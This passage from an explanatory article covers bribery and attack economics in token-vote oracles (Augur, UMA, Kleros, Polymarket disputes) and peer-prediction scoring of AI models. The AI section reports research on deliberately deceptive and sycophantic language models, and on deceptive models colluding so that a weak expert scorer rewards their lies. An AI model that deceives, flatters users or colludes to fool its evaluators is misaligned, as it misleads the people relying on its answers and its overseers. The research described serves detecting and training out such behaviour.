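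Buterin concedes that such votes may work in practice because enough people are honest anyway. Bitcoin's system for agreeing on transactions has the same theoretical weakness and has survived. In *SchellingCoin*, he had already called it absurd to expect a voter with 1% of the votes to overturn the true answer with a tiny bribe. He argued that people rarely reason that far, and that those who profit from the system would try to silence the voter.

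### Augur's fork

The bribe works because a false majority is as well paid as an honest one. In Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, the general complaint is that an attack costs nothing once the attacker is large enough to win. Augur, a prediction market on Ethereum, tries to make winning expensive too. Its white paper, *Augur* (2015), describes the following procedure in its revised version:

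1. Whoever creates a market names a reporter and puts down a deposit of Augur's token, called REP. After the event, the reporter has 24 hours to state the outcome, with the deposit as the stake. If the reporter misses the deadline, anyone may report, and the first to do so gets the deposit if the report proves correct.
2. Anyone who disagrees can stake REP on another outcome. If the stakes on it reach a required amount, called the dispute bond, it becomes the provisional outcome. Otherwise people get their stakes back.
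3. Others can dispute the new outcome in turn, with larger and larger bonds. The first round lasts up to a day and later ones up to a week. When a round passes without a successful dispute, the provisional outcome becomes final.
4. If a bond reaches 2.5% of all REP, the token itself splits, or forks. Each possible outcome gets its own version of Augur, and holders have up to 60 days to move their tokens into one of them. They can't move back. The version that attracts the most tokens decides the market.

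Suppose the first reporter stakes 100 tokens on "yes". A successful dispute for "no" takes 200 tokens, twice the stake on "yes". If "no" becomes final, the reporter loses the 100 tokens. Augur destroys 20 of them and gives the other 80 to the people who staked the 200, a return of 40%. If someone disputes "no" instead, the next bond is 300 tokens, and each bond after that is double the last. The 40% return is meant to attract people who can see that an outcome is false, even if they have no bet on it.

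Augur's fork is meant to deter false reports without ever being used, because a fork delays every other unsettled market until it ends. The threat depends on traders refusing to use a market whose reporters have lied. Tokens in the false version would then earn no fees and be worth nothing, even if that version won the fork.

The white paper calculates how much the tokens must be worth to make an attack unprofitable. Suppose Augur's markets hold $100 million, and other markets that copy its results hold another $50 million. An attacker could steal at most $150 million. If honest holders move half of all the tokens to the true version, the attacker needs the other half to win, and those tokens become worthless. The attack therefore loses money if all the tokens together are worth more than $300 million, three times the money in Augur's own markets. Augur aims for five times, and raises its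 trading fees when the tokens are worth less than that.

The fork also weakens Miller's bribe, because a holder who moves to the false version is left with worthless tokens whichever side wins. A promise to pay only if the attack fails therefore isn't enough to persuade holders to move there.

All of this depends on traders being able to tell which version is true. The white paper gives an example in which they can't. Serena creates a market that settles on whatever her own website says, and changes the website after every dispute. However the market ends, some honest reporters lose money. Augur also can't measure how much money is bet on its results in outside markets, so it can't guarantee that an attack would be unprofitable.

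### UMA's voters and Kleros's juries

UMA has no fork, and all its voters hold the same token. *DVM 2.0* sets out the rules UMA introduced in 2023. Holders lock up their tokens, then vote in secret and reveal their votes in a 48-hour round. Anyone who votes for the losing answer, or doesn't vote, loses 0.1% of her stake. The winners share the forfeited tokens in proportion to their own stakes.

If 80% of the staked tokens vote for the winning answer, each winner gains 0.025%, and a voter with $1 million staked ends up $1,250 better off by winning than by losing. If she also has a bet that will pay $100,000 when the false answer wins, she gains by voting for that answer if she thinks her vote has more than about a 1% chance of swinging the result. Freeman and colleagues would set her reward by the size of that bet, but UMA's penalty doesn't depend on it.

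The penalties only move tokens from one voter to another. Voters' regular income comes from new tokens, which go to everyone with a stake, however they vote. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* gives the rate as 0.155 tokens a second, or nearly 5 million a year. These new tokens reduce the share of the total supply held by people who don't stake. UMA chose the penalty so that someone who staked and never voted would roughly break even.

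A result needs the support of 65% of the staked tokens, and at least 5 million tokens have to vote. Otherwise the question goes to another round, and after four delays UMA can delete it. The truth can therefore win only if at most 35% of the stake is wrong or absent. When it does win, a voter who was wrong gives up at most about 0.154% of her stake. A promise to pay her 0.16% of her stake for voting wrongly if the attack fails would outweigh that loss.

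UMA relies mainly on a different deterrent, the fall in the token's price that would follow a corrupt vote. Voters have to wait seven days to withdraw their tokens, so they can't easily sell before the price drops. But UMA acknowledges that the tokens would probably keep some value. And unlike in an Augur fork, honest voters would lose as much per token as the attackers.

Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, draws jurors at random, and each staked token has the same chance of being drawn. Jurors who vote with the majority share the fees and take tokens from those who don't. The losing party can pay for an appeal to a jury about twice the size. Larger juries help mostly against an attacker who holds a minority of the staked tokens. Someone with 30% of the stake has a 22% chance of filling most of the seats on a jury of three, 13% on a jury of seven and 5% on a jury of fifteen. Someone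 with 60% has a 65% chance on a jury of three and 79% on a jury of fifteen.

### Why extra accounts don't help, and large holders do

A token vote weights accounts by the tokens they hold, so thirty fake accounts don't count as thirty raters, as they would on a review site. Someone who splits 1,000 tokens among a hundred accounts keeps the same votes, rewards and penalties, and under Kleros the same expected number of jury seats. The center therefore doesn't have to check anyone's identity, as it would under most of the mechanisms described so far.

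A voter's influence depends on how many tokens she owns, not on how many accounts she opens, and she can buy more tokens regardless of what she knows. Splitting tokens across accounts is free, which also hides how concentrated ownership is. If ten accounts hold most of the votes, they may belong to ten people or to two.

### Disputes on Polymarket

Polymarket, a large prediction market, uses such votes for bets about politics, war and business. According to Polymarket Guide's *Oracles*, Polymarket uses automatic data feeds for questions such as cryptocurrency prices, and sends UMA the questions with no single official answer. Polymarket's own staff decide outcomes on its separate US platform.

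Polymarket's *Resolution* explains how a question reaches a vote. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the answer stands. An objector has to match the bond, and the first objection only leads to a second proposal. If someone objects to that too, token holders debate the question for a day or two and then vote. The winner of the dispute gets half of the loser's bond, $375, so objecting just to win that money is worthwhile only if the objector is more than two-thirds sure of winning. But $750 is little to risk for someone with a large bet on the question who wants to force a vote.

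The largest disputes have been about what words mean:

- In 2025, people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. On June 25 he wore an outfit that the BBC and others called a suit, but the market was heading for "no", as *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* reported. The Defiant puts the sum at $237 million.
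- In December 2025, token holders voted on whether Polymarket had launched its own US platform. It had opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders who had bet more than $59 million disagreed about whether that counted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).
- In June 2026, the United States and Iran announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. A $345 million market required a "permanent" end to hostilities. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported that the result now depended on token holders, nine of whom controlled half of the voting power.

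In such cases the true answer isn't obvious, so voters have to guess which reading the others will choose. Several people told DL News that the penalties discourage holders from voting for what they believe. This is the Yes Man problem again, with a few large holders as the boss. UMA keeps votes secret until the end so that people vote independently, but it also sends them to a public chat to discuss the question first. Buterin had worried about voters who announce their choice in advance. Barron's (2026) found that one market, about Presidents Trump and Xi, seemed to move because a voter with about 10% of the votes announced a "yes" in the chat.

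Voters often have bets of their own. The Wall Street Journal examined blockchain records in May 2026 and found, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts. The ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes, and at least one voter had money on the outcome in about one dispute in five.

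Barron's found a much higher rate in a random sample of 50 disputed predictions. In 36 of them, at least one voter had a bet on the result, and every one of these voters voted in line with their bet. Someone who sincerely thinks the answer is "yes" may well bet on "yes" and vote for it too, so this alone doesn't show dishonesty, but nobody can tell which votes were sincere. Both counts are probably too low, because a voter can bet from an account that nobody has connected to her.

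### The operators' defense and the new rules

Polymarket told the Journal that only 0.2% of its contracts lead to a UMA vote, according to Webull. One voter, known as "Scout", said he routinely bets on disputes he helps decide, and defended the practice.

UMA says that 98% of proposed answers go undisputed, and that more than 80% of disputes are about whether it is too early to settle. On those figures, about 0.4% of all proposals are challenged on accuracy and 99.6% are not. UMA presents the 99.6% as how often its voters agree on questions that reach a vote, but it doesn't measure how votes turn out.

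The low dispute rate counts in the system's favor, since the threat of a vote may keep most proposals honest. But most questions, such as who won a match, have answers that nobody would bother to dispute. The few markets that reach a vote can be very large, and they are becoming more common. The Defiant counted more than 1,150 disputed markets in roughly the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

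In response, UMA raised the agreement needed for a result from a bare majority to 65% and began showing voters any clarifications that Polymarket has issued. The higher threshold stops a narrow majority from imposing an answer, but it also lets anyone with more than 35% of the staked tokens block one. Nine holders with half of the votes can no longer decide a question by themselves, but together they can block a result.

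UMA has also limited who may propose answers. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* reports that the approved list included users with more than 20 past proposals and over 95% accuracy. Critics called this a step toward central control and said clearer market rules would help more.

As of December 2026, UMA still uses such a list, although Polymarket's guide says anyone can propose. An automated system run by Risk Labs, the organization that develops UMA, now also reviews proposals. It can let a simple sports result through after as little as 15 minutes. If it flags a proposal, the objection period stays open until Risk Labs' staff end it. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* describes an emergency procedure that lets authorized accounts step in for some groups of linked questions. None of these changes stops voters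 from betting on the questions they decide.

### Reviews on a blockchain

If voters can't agree on what counts as a suit, they will find it even harder to agree on whether a picture is good, so designs that use this approach for reviews tend to add another check.

*DARSAN* (Thottungal Valapu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) proposes a review system for NFTs, digital collectibles whose ownership a blockchain records. Honest reviews are scarce because owners want to resell at a high price and prospective buyers want the price to fall. In DARSAN, a reviewer's influence depends on her expertise points, which she can't buy, and the reviewers with the most points in a field count as its experts.

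The experts first rate a new item from 0 to 5, and the marketplace lists it only if their average rating, weighted by expertise, is high enough. Anyone can then review the item and predict its popularity. Reviewers gain expertise in two ways. First, an expert can endorse a review, which raises the expertise of the review's writer and of anyone who endorsed that writer before. Second, after the sale, the program compares each prediction with actual demand on a scale from 0 to 1. Reviewers whose squared error is below the group's average share a pool of points in inverse proportion to their errors.

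Suppose demand turns out to be 0.70, and Ann, Bob and Carol, who are equally expert, predicted 0.60, 0.30 and 0.75. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.0025, which average about 0.058. Bob gets nothing. Carol gets 80% of the pool and Ann gets 20%, unless the marketplace's cap on the reward for very small errors narrows the gap.

This isn't a proper scoring rule. A reviewer who thinks that demand will be either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, earns more on average by predicting one of them than by predicting 0.5, since a near-perfect guess earns so much. Reviewers lose no expertise for a wrong prediction, and they get their small deposits back unless the marketplace detects spam. One person could therefore open eleven accounts, predict 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and be sure that one prediction would be close.

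DARSAN pays the experts from sales revenue or from the entry fees of rejected items, so it doesn't depend on later reviewers' money. But sales check only its predictions of popularity. It relies on agreement among the experts to judge quality, and the marketplace has to choose the first experts well.

Thottungal Valapu and colleagues tested DARSAN in simulations rather than on a live marketplace. When the first experts were suitable, honest reviewers gained influence and the group of experts improved, even with some malicious participants. As of February 2023, none of the five largest NFT marketplaces had a rating or review system. The paper also mentions a proposal for marketplaces that sell data from connected devices, in which device owners gain reputation when buyers use their data and review it favorably. Steemit, where users can profit by voting for their own posts, is one of the few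 related systems to have reached the public.

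## AI models as raters and as the thing rated

Companies that develop language models, the programs behind chatbots, need ratings of answers they can't easily check, both to compare models and to train them. A common shortcut is to have another model grade the answers, but the grader may be less capable than the model it grades and may give high marks to a convincing mistake.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction. A weaker model only has to predict one model's answer after reading another's, so it doesn't have to decide which answer is right.

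### Turning predictability into a score

The rater in this method is a model called the source, and the reference rater is a model called the target. A third model, called the expert, makes the forecast that the center calculated in Miller and colleagues' version. Despite its name, the expert can be much weaker than the other two.

1. Several models answer the same question in free text.
2. The expert sees the question, and three earlier questions with the target's answers. The researchers record the probability it gives to the target's actual new answer.
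3. They repeat this with the source's answers included.
4. The source's score is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

$$\log \Pr(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr(A_t).$$

Each model takes a turn as source with every target, and the center adds up its scores. In the paper's example, three models called Eve, Ruth and Grace answer a question about the law of evidence, and Eve's answer involves a "mind-reading specialist". The logarithm for Grace's answer is −309.0 without Eve's answer and −325.4 with it, so Eve loses 16.4 points. Ruth finishes with 34.9 points, Grace with 33.8 and Eve with −16.7. (These totals include points for how well each answer predicts itself, which the proof leaves out. The order is the same without them.)

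### What the theorems assume

If the expert's probabilities are correct, a model's average score is the mutual information between its answers and the others'. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher average score. Honesty here means giving the answer the model arrived at, even if it is wrong. The proof assumes that all the models, including the experts, share a prior.

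A second theorem covers models with different priors, as long as the priors all come from the same distribution and don't differ too much. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough models. Suppose a question has four options, and no model ever gives any option less than a 1% chance, even after seeing another model's answer. To be 95% sure that no model can gain more than 0.5 points per comparison by lying, the theorem requires about 1,300 participants and as many experts. For scale, an honest answer earns at most 1.4 points per comparison on average. Fewer models may be enough in practice, but the experiments used at most 16 participants and six experts.

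A person can change her behavior as soon as she hears about a payment, but a finished model will usually answer as before unless someone trains it on the score or it works out during the test how to score well. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that, from their theory alone, one would expect the method to work only on models trained with it. Their tests on existing models therefore measure whether the score can distinguish good answers from bad ones, not whether it makes models honest.

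### A weak expert against a weak judge

The researchers collected 37,079 questions on 85 subjects, from mathematics to law. They had copies of the same model answer the questions and told some copies to give false but extremely convincing answers, for instance by citing academic sources. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly measures a model's size, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion. For comparison, the experts also acted as judges, grading each answer from 1 to 10.

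When the participants were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge was worse than random guessing at identifying honest answers. Peer prediction still worked well when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. The same trend appeared when the participants came from three different model families, and when the deceptive model had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback.

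Peer prediction tended to work better when the expert was weaker. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert has to rely on the source, so a false answer hurts its forecast more and scores worse. The source's answer makes little difference to a strong expert's forecast because the expert can largely work out the answer by itself.

However, the results for individual pairs are uneven. In this test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question:

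| Expert | Participants | Questions on which the honest copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 0.36 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | 79% |
| SmolLM, 0.36 billion | SmolLM, 0.36 billion | 54% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | 44% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion | 81% |

The third expert did worse than a coin toss, although the participants were more than twice its size, and the fourth did best despite being much larger than the participants. Anyone using the method would first need to test the expert on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

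Peer prediction is also a poor substitute for a good judge when the aim is to find correct answers. The next table shows how closely the scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, for participant models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
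| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

At 1 billion parameters and above, the judge did better, and with the largest expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The theorems don't cover collusion. In a test with four participants, a 7-billion-parameter expert penalized deception when one model was deceptive but rewarded it once two were. A 360-million-parameter expert still favored honesty with two deceptive models and gave mixed results with three.

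### Training on the score

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the score could repair a dishonest model. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy from 51% to as low as 34%. They then used a 135-million-parameter expert to score answers from four models, one of them deceptive, and trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer higher-scoring answers. This recovered more than half of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the grades of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

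Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method still works when a model learns to maximize the score. But they scored a fixed set of answers in advance, so the model could not try out answers that might fool the expert. The experiment is better evidence that peer prediction can pick out useful training examples.

A later experiment did train a model directly on its own scores. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion, and had it generate 64 responses to each. Every response included an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". They scored the 64 responses with the Bayesian truth serum, as if each came from a different person,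 and trained the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two methods that need the correct answers gave similar results and used considerably less computing power than the truth serum. The researchers trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

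An honest response provably scores higher on average than a sycophantic one if the group is large enough, but this does not prove that training will make the model less sycophantic. If all 64 responses agree and correctly predict that they will, they all score zero, and the model has nothing to learn from. Training can even reward the model for moving toward that point, because an answer that has just become universal is still more common than predicted. Two training runs got stuck this way. The model would also score just as well by always giving the opposite of its real answer, though training is unlikely to lead there if the model starts out mostly honest.

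### When models make the same mistakes

The truth serum rewards the model for sticking to its own view, even when the user is right. Comparing models helps only if they make different mistakes.

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, and "yes" is correct half the time. Model A is always right. Models B and C are right 80% of the time and make exactly the same mistakes. If the expert knows how often the models agree, A earns an average of 0.19 points for predicting each of the others, or 0.39 in total after rounding. B earns 0.19 for predicting A and 0.69 for predicting C, or 0.89 in total, and C earns the same total. Each model still does best by giving its own answer, but the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

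Real models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The overlap is substantial, and larger for more accurate models. This is a problem for peer prediction, since better models won't necessarily be more independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different companies, on 568 questions with known outcomes. Their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that similar training data and similar use of human feedback in training may be responsible. However, it defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who knew the exact probabilities would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, so these figures probably overstate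 how similar the models' reasoning is.

Qiu and colleagues checked whether their peer prediction method merely rewards similarity to an honest majority. They used different model families in one test and equal numbers of honest and deceptive models in another, and the method still worked. But neither test rules out mistakes that honest models from different families share. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a 2026 warning by Denisov-Blanch and others that polling models doesn't consistently improve accuracy and can amplify shared misconceptions.

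In *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, Robertson (2026) runs one model repeatedly instead of using other models. Measuring only the information that two runs share would understate what the model knows. If each run answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, two runs agree only 82% of the time. They share 0.22 nats of information, although each answer contains 0.37 nats about the correct answer.

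One of Robertson's scoring rules avoids this problem. The center asks the model the same question twice, and the score is −1 if the answers differ. If they match, the center asks other random questions until the model gives that answer again. The score is the number of these other questions minus one. A model that uses four answers equally often, and always gives the same answer to the same question, scores 3 on average because the center needs an average of four other questions. A model that always answers "A" scores 0.

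Robertson proves that this correctly measures, on average, how much information the answers carry about the questions. But a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also scores 3, so repeated runs can't detect a model's consistent mistakes, though they do remove the influence of mistakes it shares with other models.

### Predicting one written review from another

Language models can also help a center rate what people write, because they can estimate, for any text, the probabilities that peer prediction needs. Nobody could write down those probabilities for every possible review of a restaurant or a paper.

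Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, give a language model one person's review and score that person by the logarithm of the probability the model then assigns to another person's review. They prove that careful, honest reviewing is approximately an equilibrium if the model's estimates are accurate enough.

A reviewer could still score well by writing in the usual style or summarizing the abstract, because both also help predict the next review. Lu and colleagues therefore have a model rewrite all the reviews in a standard form and remove superficial content. In a second version, the predicting model is also given the paper's abstract, so repeating the abstract adds no information.

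They tested the first version on Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants and on 911 reviews of 300 papers from a 2020 machine-learning conference. Average scores fell when they replaced a review with one about a different restaurant or paper, or deleted every second sentence.

They then replaced human reviews of the papers with reviews written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table shows the average drop in score over 500 comparisons. It also shows an estimate of how often the human review would have scored higher, which assumes that the differences followed a bell curve, as they roughly did.

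| Replacement | Average drop without the abstract | Human review scores higher | Average drop with the abstract | Human review scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 review | 10.0 | 70% | 9.2 | 74% |
| GPT-4 review | 2.9 | 56% | 5.4 | 64% |

The two versions use different scales, so the percentages are the better comparison. Showing the model the abstract helped, especially against GPT-4, but the human review would still have scored lower about a third of the time. Paying reviewers based on one comparison would therefore often reward the wrong one, though averaging over many reviews would be more reliable.

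GPT-4 is far behind the models available in December 2026. Lu and colleagues concede that their method would be largely unnecessary if models came to write better reviews than careful humans do. They also didn't test reviewers who were trying to maximize their scores.

### Raters who paste in a model's answers

Writing style offers some clues that a model wrote a review. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written responses had noticed some written by models. Fourteen of the 44 had noticed very similar responses from different workers. These clues are missing when a worker only clicks "toxic" or "not toxic".

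Workers who paste in labels from the same AI model can earn money for agreeing without doing any work, much as students can agree on essay grades by all grading on length. If the model labels half the comments toxic, two such workers each score 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, even though the rule penalizes them for matching on different comments.

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have the center get its own labels from a model. The center still rewards agreement about the same comment, but it chooses the comment for the penalty from those its model gave the same label. If its model and the workers' model always agree, two workers who paste their model's labels will match on both comments and score zero.

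Honest workers can still earn money because they sometimes disagree with the model on the same comments. Suppose two honest workers each label as toxic 80% of the comments that the model calls toxic, and their labels match on 88% of these comments. Their labels for two different comments from this group would match 68% of the time, so their score is 0.88 − 0.68 = 0.20.

A model doesn't always give the same label twice. When Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested five models, two sets of labels from the same model usually still had something in common after they controlled for a third set. This breaks the assumption behind their strongest guarantee, which covers workers who form their own opinion and then mix it with the model's answer. A weaker condition, that people's labels have more in common with each other than with the model's, generally held if the center used the same model as the cheats.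 That is enough to make honest work pay better than simply pasting the model's answers or guessing on some or all of the questions.

The correction's ability to find cheats was tested on real datasets in which some workers were replaced with simulated ones who pasted GPT-4's labels, guessed at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen real worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, averaged over different mixtures of cheats.

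| Task | Correlated agreement | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive comments | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic comments | 89% | 91% |
| Which of two model-written answers is better | 70% | 85% |

The correction made the most difference in the last task, where GPT-4's labels had more in common with an expert's than two experts' labels had with each other. In the worst tenth of the mixtures for that task, the uncorrected score reached at most 43%, and the corrected score at most 77%. The center can save money by getting model labels for only some of the items. In most cases, labeling half of them was enough for the corrected score to beat the uncorrected one. But the cheats were simulated in existing data, so the test didn't show whether the payments would persuade real workers to stop pasting.

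The center also has to guess which model the cheats use. It can score each worker using several candidate models and keep the lowest score. If every cheat uses a different model, older statistical methods that look for unusual workers do well, because the cheats no longer agree with one another.

The correction pays workers only for what the model's labels miss, which makes sense when human judgment is the standard, as it is for people's preferences. On questions of fact, a model may be more accurate than the workers, and Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that the correction could then reward workers for sharing the same mistakes. Careful workers who agreed with the model on everything would earn nothing, just like workers who pasted its labels.
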